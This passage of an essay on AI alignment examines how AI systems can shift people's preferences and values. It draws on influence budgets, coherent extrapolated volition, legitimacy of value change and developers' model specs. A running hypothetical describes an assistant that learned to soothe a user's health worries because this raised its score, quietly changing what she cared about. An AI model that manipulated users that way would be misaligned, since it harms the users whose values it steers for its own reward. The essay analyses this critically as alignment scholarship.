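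- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. It requires $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$, where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers favour different actions in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ can give less weight to distant conflict.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far preferences may move from a baseline.
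- Epistemic integrity requires that the system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It does not cover moral disagreement.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to put more weight on keeping the person's options open when it is less sure what they want. Kanwal and Tran describe this one in words and give no inequality for it.

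The bounded-influence constraint works like a budget. Kanwal and Tran define the divergence at time $t$ between a policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi_0$ as

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi},\, \bar\theta_t^{\,\pi_0}\big),$$

where $\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi}$ is the average preference state that policy $\pi$ would produce by time $t$, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The policy must then satisfy

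$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t.$$

$B$ is the total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit at any one time. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline, which would let the system interest a pupil in chemistry without using much of its budget.

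### Putting the budget to the test

Suppose Alice's concern for her health would stay at 8 out of 10 under the baseline, but her assistant lowers it to 6 during a ten-week period. A drop in the first week uses 20 units of the budget, because the gap of 2 counts once for each of the ten weeks, while a drop in the last week uses only 2. With a budget of 10, the assistant may make the change only if it waits, even though Alice will still live with the change after the ten weeks end.

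Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 2, the formula allows Alice's concern to fall from 8 to 6 overnight, but not from 8 to 5 over ten years. Because it uses averages, the formula also misses some changes completely. If a recommender is equally likely to turn a moderate reader into an extremist on either side, the reader's expected position stays the same and the measured influence is zero.

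These faults look fixable. A designer could limit how fast the gap grows and compare whole distributions of outcomes, as the zero-influence target does. Kanwal and Tran present their formalism as a sketch to build on.

Even in combination, the constraints may still allow troubling changes to what people want, and this problem is harder to fix. They do offer some protection, since a system that converted Bob with false conspiracy theories would breach epistemic integrity even if he later endorsed the whole process. But suppose that Alice's assistant soothes her worries without saying anything false. Her factual beliefs are no worse, and her inner coherence has improved because her fondness for burgers no longer conflicts with her concern for health. The formula doesn't distinguish between a change in the want and a change in the value. Alice is content with the change when she looks back,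 but the assistant helped make her the person who endorses it. Empowerment matters most when the system is unsure what she wants, and her contentment may give it little reason for doubt.

That leaves the influence budget to protect her, but Kanwal and Tran do not say how large it should be. They also leave open the baseline, the other tolerances, the measures of distance and conflict, and how to divide preferences into layers. They describe these as modelling decisions that reflect empirical assumptions and moral commitments. They call the constraints "meta-preferences", but the formalism does not require the numbers to come from the person whose preferences are at stake. The system also has to infer that person's preferences and beliefs from behaviour.

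The choice of baseline is especially important for people with harmful habits. Suppose that a man's desire to gamble would stay at 8 out of 10 if nobody intervened. If inaction is the baseline, a support chatbot that lowers it to 3 uses as much of the budget as a betting app that raises someone else's from 3 to 8, because both changes are the same size. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but not for cases of addiction, discrimination or violence, where intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency.

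The designer could instead use a good addiction counsellor as the baseline. If the counsellor would have reduced the man's desire to gamble to 3, the chatbot's help uses none of the budget, and a chatbot that left him at 8 would depart from the baseline. But a designer who chooses the counsellor has decided that the man would be better off wanting to gamble less. Kanwal and Tran accept that some such decision is unavoidable, because alignment is underdetermined until someone says which changes in preference count as improvements.

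## Aligning to what people would want on reflection

An obvious candidate to judge which changes in Alice's preferences are improvements is Alice herself, with more knowledge and more time to think. An idealised target is an estimate, starting from a person's actual preferences, of what she would want after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. The system is judged against that estimate. The best-known version in AI alignment applies the idea to all of humanity.

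### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this from one missing fact to much larger changes. A very powerful AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if four things were true of them:

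- They knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They thought faster or for longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They were more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
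- They had "grown up farther together", arguing with and influencing one another instead of each reflecting alone.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean the gap between a person and their extrapolated volition. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the volition if someone explained it. At a medium distance, agreement would take long education and argument. At a long distance, the person's present self would find the volition incomprehensible.

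The volition is "coherent" where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly oppose them. A firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake.

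Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid locking in present values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Programmers today could be making equally bad mistakes without knowing it. CEV therefore has the AI work out what people would want, which can include moral growth. The AI may even replace CEV with a different procedure if people's extrapolated wishes favor one.

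Extrapolation is supposed to pick out only the changes in people's views that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding themselves better. Arbital rejects the alternative of having the AI predict what people will think in a thousand years and act on that, because the AI would itself affect what they came to think, and because people left to themselves might by then have damaged their own minds.

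But the original proposal does not completely escape the AI's influence. The AI looks ahead for things that people will predictably regret, and its own actions would be among the main forces shaping that future. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still working out how to stop this from becoming an infinite regress. One of his examples shows that there may be no correct prediction for the AI to act on. If it predicts that you will want a banana tomorrow and gives you one, you won't want it, but if it predicts that you won't and gives you none, you will complain that you wanted one.

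### One privileged reward function

Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a "privileged reward" target. In a DR-MDP, this means choosing one cognitive state $\theta^*$ and scoring every step by its ratings, $R_{\theta^*}$. The formula is the initial-reward target's with $\theta^*$ in place of $\theta_0$. The person need not ever be in the privileged state, and it may not even be reachable, since no assistant could turn Alice into someone who knows everything relevant to her life. Carroll and colleagues leave unreachable states out of their model for simplicity, so including an idealised Alice would mean extending it.

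This target's main advantage is that it can count a satisfied person as badly served. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using a system, and the system keeps him that way. He rates every step at 100. The real-time, final, initial and myopic targets all score this as a complete success, because the actual Bob never objects. But if a Bob who knew the theories were false would share original Bob's ratings, this target scores every step as a failure, however content the actual Bob is. The system also can't improve its score by making Bob easier to please, since his later ratings don't count.

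Alice's case is less certain, because her assistant might soothe her worries without saying anything false. But a better-informed Alice would know that her assistant had learned to soothe her because doing so raised its score. She might well conclude that her contentment was poor evidence that she was living as she wanted.

A privileged reward can still produce bad results for the person who lives with them. If Derek's ambition to be a poet survives full information and long reflection, an assistant serving idealised Derek will push the actual Derek into a life he hates. The mathematics also doesn't identify $\theta^*$. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the target if the designer picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but they think picking one is hard in complex settings.

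Aligning to what people would want on reflection also risks paternalism. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they do it badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's "own good". In his view, if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But if Alice's assistant has to follow the everyday rule, the target loses much of its advantage, because people who have been successfully manipulated often hear the argument and still disagree.

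### When reflection has more than one endpoint

An idealised target gives a single answer only if reflection leads to one. Suppose Alice is deciding how much her health matters compared with easy evenings among friends. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to health, from 0 to 1. She volunteers on a hospital ward where patients have complications of an illness like hers, which moves $w$ towards 1, and she spends a summer with relatives whose lives centre on long shared meals, which moves it towards 0. For illustration, suppose the experience she has first moves $w$ halfway to its endpoint, but the later one moves it only a quarter of the way because her outlook has begun to settle.

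| Order | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, then summer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Summer, then ward | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

If she keeps to her diet whenever $w$ is above 0.5, she keeps to it in the first case and drops it in the second. Both Alices have had the same experiences and know the same facts, but one remembers the meals as a pleasant temptation, while the other remembers the ward as a reason to enjoy life while she can. Order would still matter if the second experience affected her as strongly as the first. The final weights would then be 0.38 and 0.63, and the two Alices would swap decisions.

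The people Alice reflects with and her starting point can have the same effect. She might reach one view among marathon runners and another among chefs, so the result of "growing up farther together" depends on whom she grows up with. Asking each version of Alice whether she reflected well doesn't help, because each will probably approve of the route that led to her own view, just as converted Bob would approve of his.

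Nobody knows how often real people's reflection would diverge like this. More evidence and argument might bring the two Alices together, and many disagreements shrink when people learn more. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in someone's extrapolated volition "spread", and says that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different "self-consistent attractors" or to essentially the same place. He would accept any of several endpoints as long as the resulting world was a good one to live in. That is reasonable for small differences, but it requires a judgment about which worlds are good, and the extrapolation was supposed to provide that judgment.

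Actual people could inspect the endpoints and choose between them, but they would be judging by their present values. Arbital imagines the Greeks looking at the output of their own CEV and being horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in combat. But if people never inspect the output, they may miss a technical fault that destroys them. As a compromise, Arbital suggests letting one person inspect the result and answer only yes or no, which limits the temptation to rewrite it.

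Defenders of CEV reply more directly that the AI should act only where the extrapolations agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but people would still differ over pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. This works well for a superintelligence guarding against disasters. Alice's two reflective selves would also agree on some things, such as wanting accurate blood tests. But they disagree about her diet, and her assistant has to say something when she asks what to have for dinner.

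The second reply is to keep options open. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where there are several attractors, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". In other words, it should preserve the acceptable possibilities and let people choose. For Alice, this could mean suggesting meals that fit her diet and that she can share with friends. This is good advice when waiting does little harm. But some options don't stay open, and people sometimes have good reasons to close one. Alice asked her assistant to close one when she told it to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

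### Values that have to be lived with

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that "knowing more" can't always leave a person's values unchanged. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say they love their new lives, but that no human could understand what it is like. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Such an experience can be "epistemically transformative", meaning it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and "personally transformative", meaning it changes what they care about most. Someone who hasn't had the experience therefore can't work out its value to them by imagining it.

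Suppose Alice is unsure whether to have children. An idealised version of her who has never been a parent lacks some of the most relevant knowledge. One who has been a parent may have acquired a parent's values along with that knowledge, so it would be no surprise if she recommended parenthood.

A defender can answer that the AI doesn't need to imagine Alice's point of view. Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation as approximating what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, or watched what you thought after fifty more years of growing up. A good enough model could predict what Alice would say as a mother and what she would say if she remained childless. This answers Paul's point about ignorance, at least in principle, but not her point about changing values. If each Alice prefers her own life, the AI can predict both preferences accurately and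 still not know which to follow. It could weigh the two selves, as Pettigrew proposes. It could also imagine an Alice who remembers both lives, but her opinion might depend on which life she remembered living first.

Requiring more agreement for a recommendation than for a warning would stop the AI from pushing Alice into a life she can't yet understand. It would also make the AI slow to recommend anything whose value people discover only by living with it. Keeping the option open works for a while, but Alice can't postpone the decision about children forever. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Alice can make that choice without consulting an idealised self.

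### The words people reflect with

People also need words and examples to reflect with, and chatbots now supply some of them. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, builds on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people interpret their own needs and wants through shared cultural values. On this view, people have to revise those values together, and each participant must be able to question the others' reasons. In Monti's account, a chatbot joins the conversation but isn't a full participant in this sense. It can change its replies when a user objects, but it can't examine and revise the rules its developers gave it.

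Monti adds Charles Taylor's idea of "strong evaluation", in which people judge their own desires, for example as admirable or contemptible, by the kind of person they want to be. They need a language for such distinctions to do this. Monti argues that if chatbots fill public discussion with particular terms and interpretations, they could narrow the ways people can understand themselves.

The result would be what Monti calls linguistic value capture. Value capture, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, happens when someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simpler, explicit version, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, a runner might start out loving the outdoors and end up caring mainly about the number on a fitness tracker. Monti thinks chatbots can capture values without such crude simplification, because they adapt their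 language to each user. Companies and governments could use them to steer the language in which citizens deliberate. Monti considers this a form of domination, because the public would have no say in it.

For example, Alice's assistant could habitually call her diet "restrictive" and her burger evenings "self-care". Neither description is plainly false. If she thinks hard about her life in those terms, she may conclude that she should give up the diet. More time to reflect won't necessarily correct this, because she will still be using the same words.

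Monti makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure whether chatbots have this effect. Some of the research Monti cites suggests the effect isn't uniform, since the values that language models express vary erratically with context and language. Monti replies that this makes their influence arbitrary, and that developers can still steer it. The lack of reciprocity also can't be the whole problem, because people have found good words for their lives in novels, which can't respond to their readers either. The stronger part of the argument concerns the scale of chatbot use, how closely chatbots adapt to each user, and the power of the few organisations that control them.

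If Monti is right, agreement between people's extrapolated wishes is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose millions of people have learned to describe their lives with the help of the same few chatbots. Their extrapolated wishes might agree because of this shared influence, and an AI that acts only on agreement would confidently act on those wishes.

The natural defence is to extrapolate from the person's values before AI influenced them. The AI would start with Alice's values before she had an assistant and estimate what she would want after learning more and thinking longer. Unlike the initial-reward target, this wouldn't tie her to her old opinions, because the extrapolation could revise them. This defence is good when the influence is recent and developers have records from before it began, but much weaker for someone who has talked to chatbots since childhood, because their earlier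 self had few settled values to extrapolate.

Going back also discards good influences with the bad. The assistant may have taught Alice to cook or helped her see that she was dieting out of shame. To keep those changes and remove the others, the AI would need to test how each change came about. Even after going back, the AI still has to choose which facts the earlier Alice learns first, who argues with her and how they describe her choices, so it could reintroduce the influence it was meant to remove.

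## Judging value changes by how they come about

An observer may object to how a person came to hold a value without objecting to the value itself. In the online series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and the 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A value change is legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way, whatever its content. An alignment target of this kind includes a standard for how people's values may change, as well as an account of what they value now.

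### Ammann's three premises

Ammann starts from the premise that human values are malleable. They usually change over a lifetime. People are also often unsure what they value, and resolving that uncertainty can change their values. Ammann cites both L. A. Paul's transformative experiences and aspiration, the philosopher Agnes Callard's term for working towards valuing something one can't yet fully appreciate. Someone learning to appreciate a kind of music has only an inkling of what is good about it at first, but Callard thinks that can be enough to make the effort rational.

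Ammann then claims that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and illustrates this with people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively, struggles at first, and slowly comes to love the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it.
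- Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system serves up a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, even though both now love the same music. Ammann suggests the difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person drives the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to steer the change. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the recommender serves its owner's commercial interests and may encourage compulsive viewing.

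Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure, so an elected government can be legitimate and still pass foolish laws. Judging the process avoids relying on the changed person's own verdict. That verdict wouldn't distinguish Elsa's case from Daniel's, because both are equally glad to love jazz.

The third premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become more capable of doing so. They select the information people see, and they can bias how people reason about it. Ammann treats this as fairly obvious. The argument requires only that AI systems have some effect, though its urgency depends on how large the effect is.

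Ammann's standard also distinguishes between cases that could count equally against the influence budget in *Constructive Alignment*, such as a music tutor helping Daniel and a cult's chatbot influencing Elsa.

Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries until she stopped caring much about her diet, is closer to Finley than to Elsa. Being able to redirect a change is little use to someone who can't tell that it is happening. Alice could have told her assistant to stop at any time, but she didn't know that it had learned to soothe her because this raised its score, so she had no reason to stop it.

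### Two ways for an AI system to go wrong

The more familiar danger is that AI systems will cause illegitimate value changes. Ammann points to predictions that affect what they predict, as when a recommender's prediction of what Finley will want to watch helps make Finley want to watch it.

The other danger Ammann describes, blocking legitimate changes, is easier to overlook. Ammann's argument draws on C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", which is closely related to his idea of value capture. People's values guide their attention, so when they replace a loose value with an explicit measure, they attend more closely to what the measure covers and less to everything else. Teachers at a school that judges pupils by grade averages may gradually stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. This matters because people's first attempts to say what they value are usually incomplete, and people improve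 those attempts by noticing what they left out.

AI can make this worse by applying the existing measure more thoroughly. Someone reading job applications for a firm may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should have been looking for something else. An AI system that scores applications against the firm's stated criteria will pass over that candidate more reliably than a person would, and the firm may never find out that its criteria were too narrow. Similarly, an assistant that picks hobbies to suit George's present tastes makes it less likely that he will discover a new one. Ammann grants that explicit measures are useful (grades, for example, let people compare performance across subjects) and that an organisation could make up for the narrowing in other ways.

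Ammann argues that a society which stopped people from pursuing new aspirations would be authoritarian even if they were content, because it would deny them the freedom to shape their own lives. This is a reply to the doubt that blocking a change harms anyone, since George likes the hobbies he has and can't miss a taste he never acquired. The argument is strongest when someone deliberately closes off the alternatives. It is weaker for George, because any recommendation leaves out other possibilities and he remains free to look for them himself.

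The danger of blocking changes in values also counts against the initial-reward target, which locks in the values a person starts with. It counts against a ban on influence too, since the ban would stop a system from helping Daniel learn to like jazz even if he asked.

### Binding a future self

Self-determination becomes harder to apply when a person uses it to restrict their own later choices. One commenter on Ammann's posts explores this through a series of cases. An iron rod through the skull that alters someone's personality is clearly an illegitimate cause of value change. Antidepressants also act directly on the brain, but few people object to them, so perhaps a change is legitimate if the person chose it. Yet someone can choose a medicine without foreseeing a terrible side effect, so perhaps the person has to approve of the predictable results in advance.

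In the commenter's last case, a person is paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Someone might accept one pill for the money, but each pill makes the next more acceptable. A careful person could therefore sign a legal agreement before the first pill that limits what their later self may do. The later self may object to the agreement, and the earlier self will have knowingly created this conflict. The commenter doesn't know whether that would be legitimate.

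This is a difficulty for Ammann's account because self-determination combines choosing one's values deliberately with being able to change course. Someone who signs the agreement makes a deliberate choice about their values in order to give up the ability to change course. Alice does the same with her instruction to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

Another commenter compares some value changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. The commenter would accept such a change, even though it allows no correction on the way, if the person endorses it now and would still endorse it with more knowledge and reflection. Ammann sees the appeal of this example, but doubts that each person has a single idealised self who could approve the change, or that anyone could find out what that self would say. Ammann accepts that the standard has a drawback, since it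 would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless the button somehow gave each person a way to back out, but thinks that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse.

A time limit would solve part of the problem. Alice could bind herself for three months and then decide again. This works for diets, but not for having a child, or for taking a pill whose effects would determine her new decision when the three months are up.

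### Changes that nobody intended

Elsa's cult wanted to change her, but many of the changes that AI systems cause may not be intended by anyone. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) consider professionals who use AI to support their decisions, such as a hiring manager who is committed to fairness but uses a biased AI filter to cut 250 applications to a handful. Her decision may go against her values without her knowing it. Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned that, over the years, she might come to share the filter's criteria for a good candidate.

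Buijsman and colleagues hold that a person needs values that are authentically their own to act autonomously. Many philosophers have asked whether a person endorses their motives when acting, but Buijsman and colleagues object that this ignores how the person acquired the values behind that endorsement. They propose a minimum condition for an authentic change in values: the person should be able, at least in principle, to become aware of it. Otherwise the person can't judge whether it fits their "practical identity", the central commitments that guide how they see the world, deliberate and act. The manager passes this test if she can notice that her idea of a good candidate has shifted and decide whether someone committed to fairness should accept the shift.

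In 2025, Buijsman and colleagues still described inauthentic value shifts as often a type of manipulation. Aboodi objected that if manipulation is what makes these shifts bad, inauthenticity is not a separate problem. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez reply in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026) that it is a separate problem, because changes people don't perceive can alienate them from their own identity.

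The number of cases this adds depends on what counts as manipulation. If manipulation requires an intention, the manager's filter did not manipulate her, since nobody wanted her to care less about fairness. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents a broader view, on which influence is manipulative when the method was not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. Alice's assistant would probably count as manipulative on this view, because it soothed her to raise her satisfaction. To show that inauthenticity is a separate problem, Buijsman and colleagues need a case that is not manipulative even on the broader view. One possibility is a chatbot that its developers sincerely built to give people good reasons, but that draws nearly all its examples from American life. A user in another country might slowly adopt American priorities and later find that they no longer fit the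 life she had wanted.

Aboodi could answer that people have always picked up values this way from neighbours and novels. A commenter on Ammann's posts makes a similar point about joining a new social group. People start by wearing its values as a mask and later come to hold them, which usually seems fine. Buijsman and colleagues' condition doesn't rule out all such changes, because it requires only that the person could "in principle" notice them. But someone who has drifted towards a chatbot's values could also notice if a friend pointed it out. If that is enough to meet the condition, hardly any change fails it. If people must be likely to notice without help, the condition also rules out many of the value changes that are an ordinary part of growing up.

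The condition also works better early on. If the manager notices the shift after a month, she can still judge it by her old commitment to fairness. After ten years that commitment may itself have changed, and she may approve of everything that led to the change. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that changed values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills, and that a person may resist returning to their old ones.

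The condition is hard to apply to actual conversations for a related reason. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes instructions for labelling chatbot transcripts. They define a value judgment as distorted if the AI has shifted it in a way the user doesn't endorse or that conflicts with the user's "authentic values", but they accept some shifts as appropriate, since people refine their values through dialogue. The labeller has to find evidence in the transcript, and while a user who regrets a change may leave some, a user who never noticed it probably won't. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that unnoticed changes do occur.

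Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", design that interrupts the smooth use of a system to make people reflect. A hiring tool could sometimes ask the manager to rank a few applicants before showing its own ranking. They admit that such methods need more testing. They also want systems to adapt to each user's values so that users don't adapt to the system's. This would help the user who was drifting towards American priorities, but it could create Ammann's other danger. A system that always adapts to George gives him little reason to question his values.

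Aboodi's other objection is that concern about authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Some evidence does suggest a cultural difference. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* describes research in which people in Britain, Australia and Germany saw a self that adapts to its context as less of a true self. In some Eastern cultures, people expect one another to adjust across roles and don't regard this as inauthentic. However, this evidence is about behaving differently in different settings, and someone who accepts that could still object to a foreign company's product changing what they care about. Buijsman and colleagues see people outside the West as especially at risk, because language models tend to reflect American values.

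### Norms for a role

A developer might ask how a system in a given role should behave instead of judging each person's value changes. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the proposal and gives the examples of a tutor that follows the professional ethics of teaching and a mediator that is fair and impartial.

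Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this, though they don't describe it that way. An annotator who compares two answers for OpenAI is usually judging which is more helpful or truthful, and so which better meets a standard for assistants, rather than which one they would like to receive. On this view, preferences are evidence about the standard and not the target itself. If Alice changes her mind about what she wants for dinner, a good assistant would do something different for her, but the standard for a good assistant stays the same.

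For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal that they expect society to work out further. A good assistant:

- doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another
- helps with hard choices by informing the person, without pretending to know which option is best
- gives the person's values priority over passing requests where the two conflict, and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them
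- respects other people, and so may refuse to help harm them.

By this standard, the assistant that soothed Alice fairly clearly fell short, and we can see this without weighing initial Alice against final Alice. A good dietitian would point out that a client seemed to be losing interest in his diet and ask whether he wanted that. She wouldn't calm his worries just because doing so made him happier with the service.

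Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also rely on agreement because they doubt that people will ever accept a single scale for ranking all outcomes. People with very different values can still agree that self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road. When negotiation would be too slow, a system could follow the norms people would have agreed on. When a system affects hardly anyone but its user, people don't need to agree and can run different systems. The hardest cases are when one person's system seriously harms others, but even then Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect minimum safety standards to be easier to negotiate than a ranking of everyone's preferences.

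Under this ideal, a good assistant lets people's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but the ideal doesn't include a way to tell which changes qualify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Ammann, say it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Established professions offer practical guidance, since teachers and therapists have long experience of influencing people responsibly. There is no comparable profession for companion chatbots, and the company that sells the first popular one may strongly influence what users come to expect.

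### Whether norms stay still

Norms change with technology too. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* describes a scenario in which publicly owned self-driving cars carry people from door to door. People might then care less about individual freedom and control on the road, and more about accessibility and fair access to transport. A car built to today's norms would reflect the old priorities, but a car that kept up with the new norms would follow a standard that such cars had helped to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to adapt as norms evolve, and suggest that these systems might help people negotiate new ones. That could create the same feedback loop as before, but between AI systems and a whole society.

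Norms have some advantages over one person's preferences. Alice's assistant can change her mind in private conversations over a few weeks, but it can't change dietitians' professional standards that way. Changing those takes public argument, in which people who have never used the assistant can object. This protection is weaker if most dietitians, and most of the people who might object, consult the same few assistants.

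Open negotiation also lets powerful groups influence the result. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that when people contribute values as free text, they often offer slogans such as "Family Values", which may express political loyalty or a complicated view about child welfare. Written principles can then reflect lobbying and cultural power more than what the people affected would consider wise. Agreement therefore makes a norm more legitimate only if people reached it under fair conditions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open exactly what those conditions are.

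### What two developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both have had to take a position on influence. OpenAI's position has changed considerably. An early version of its Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, this resembles a ban on influence and would stop a model from persuading someone that a conspiracy theory is false. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later, narrower version, under which models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

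The October 2026 version of the Model Spec rests on five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

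Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on explaining its reasons to the model. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. It accepts dependence on Claude when the person would endorse it on reflection, for example when someone asks for working code and doesn't want to learn programming. It also asks Claude to support people's independent thinking.

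| Provision | Position it is closest to | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: faithfulness to intent | Serving what a person cares about | What to do when the model has helped to change it |
| OpenAI: human agency | Ammann's self-determination | When help strengthens a person's judgment and when it replaces it |
| OpenAI: social and professional norms | Role-based norms | Which norms apply to a new role, or when norms conflict |
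| Anthropic: no manipulation | A standard for the means of influence | Influence that neither the model nor its developer intends |
| Anthropic: acceptable dependence | Idealised values | Whose account of the person's reflection counts |
| Anthropic: independent thinking | Ammann's self-determination | How far to encourage it in someone who would rather be told |

Both companies combine several positions, which is reasonable for a document that has to cover subjects as different as tax and grief, but the provisions can conflict. If Alice now wants an assistant that never mentions her health, being faithful to her intent means not mentioning it, while supporting her agency might mean reminding her of what she used to want.

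OpenAI's new guidance on context explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person prefers. But if the model has been soothing Alice for months, those conversations will contain the preferences it helped to produce, and reading them carefully will make it more confident that she wants to go on as she is.

Examples could show how to resolve such conflicts, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new ones, several considerations already lead to the same answer. These examples therefore don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. He otherwise finds the new spec similar to the old one, which he thinks was solid.

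Anthropic's rule about manipulation is easier to apply because it concerns particular methods. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a similar principle, which allows influencing people only through "evidence, demonstration, well-reasoned argument" and similar means. This principle works well for changes of belief, but it gives less guidance about Daniel, who came to love jazz mainly by listening to it, or Alice, whose assistant comforted her without arguing for anything. A disclosure rule would help Alice more, but only if the assistant could recognise that its comforting had become a form of influence.

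In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. It cites human autonomy and says it would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for restraint, but it doesn't make the Spec neutral. Deciding that a model should strengthen people's agency, and what counts as strengthening it, is a moral judgment about how people should form their values.

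### Who judges the standard

The same is true of every standard of legitimacy. The view that people should direct their own value changes is itself a value, which people can come to hold or abandon. Suppose that after years of consulting assistants, most people think it proper for an assistant to decide what they should care about. By their new standard, the assistants' influence is legitimate. To judge whether the change in the standard was legitimate, we need another standard, which could also have changed, and so on with no obvious end.

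One way to stop it is to find values that never change. A commenter on Ammann's posts argues that our real, final values are the ones we wouldn't want to lose, and that what we call value change is a change in the means to them. These final values could include views about how our other values should develop. But the commenter admits that people are confused about which of their values are final, and that those values drift. Developers who tried to write down the final ones today could lock in a mistake about how people may change, which would be harder to correct than a mistake about diets.

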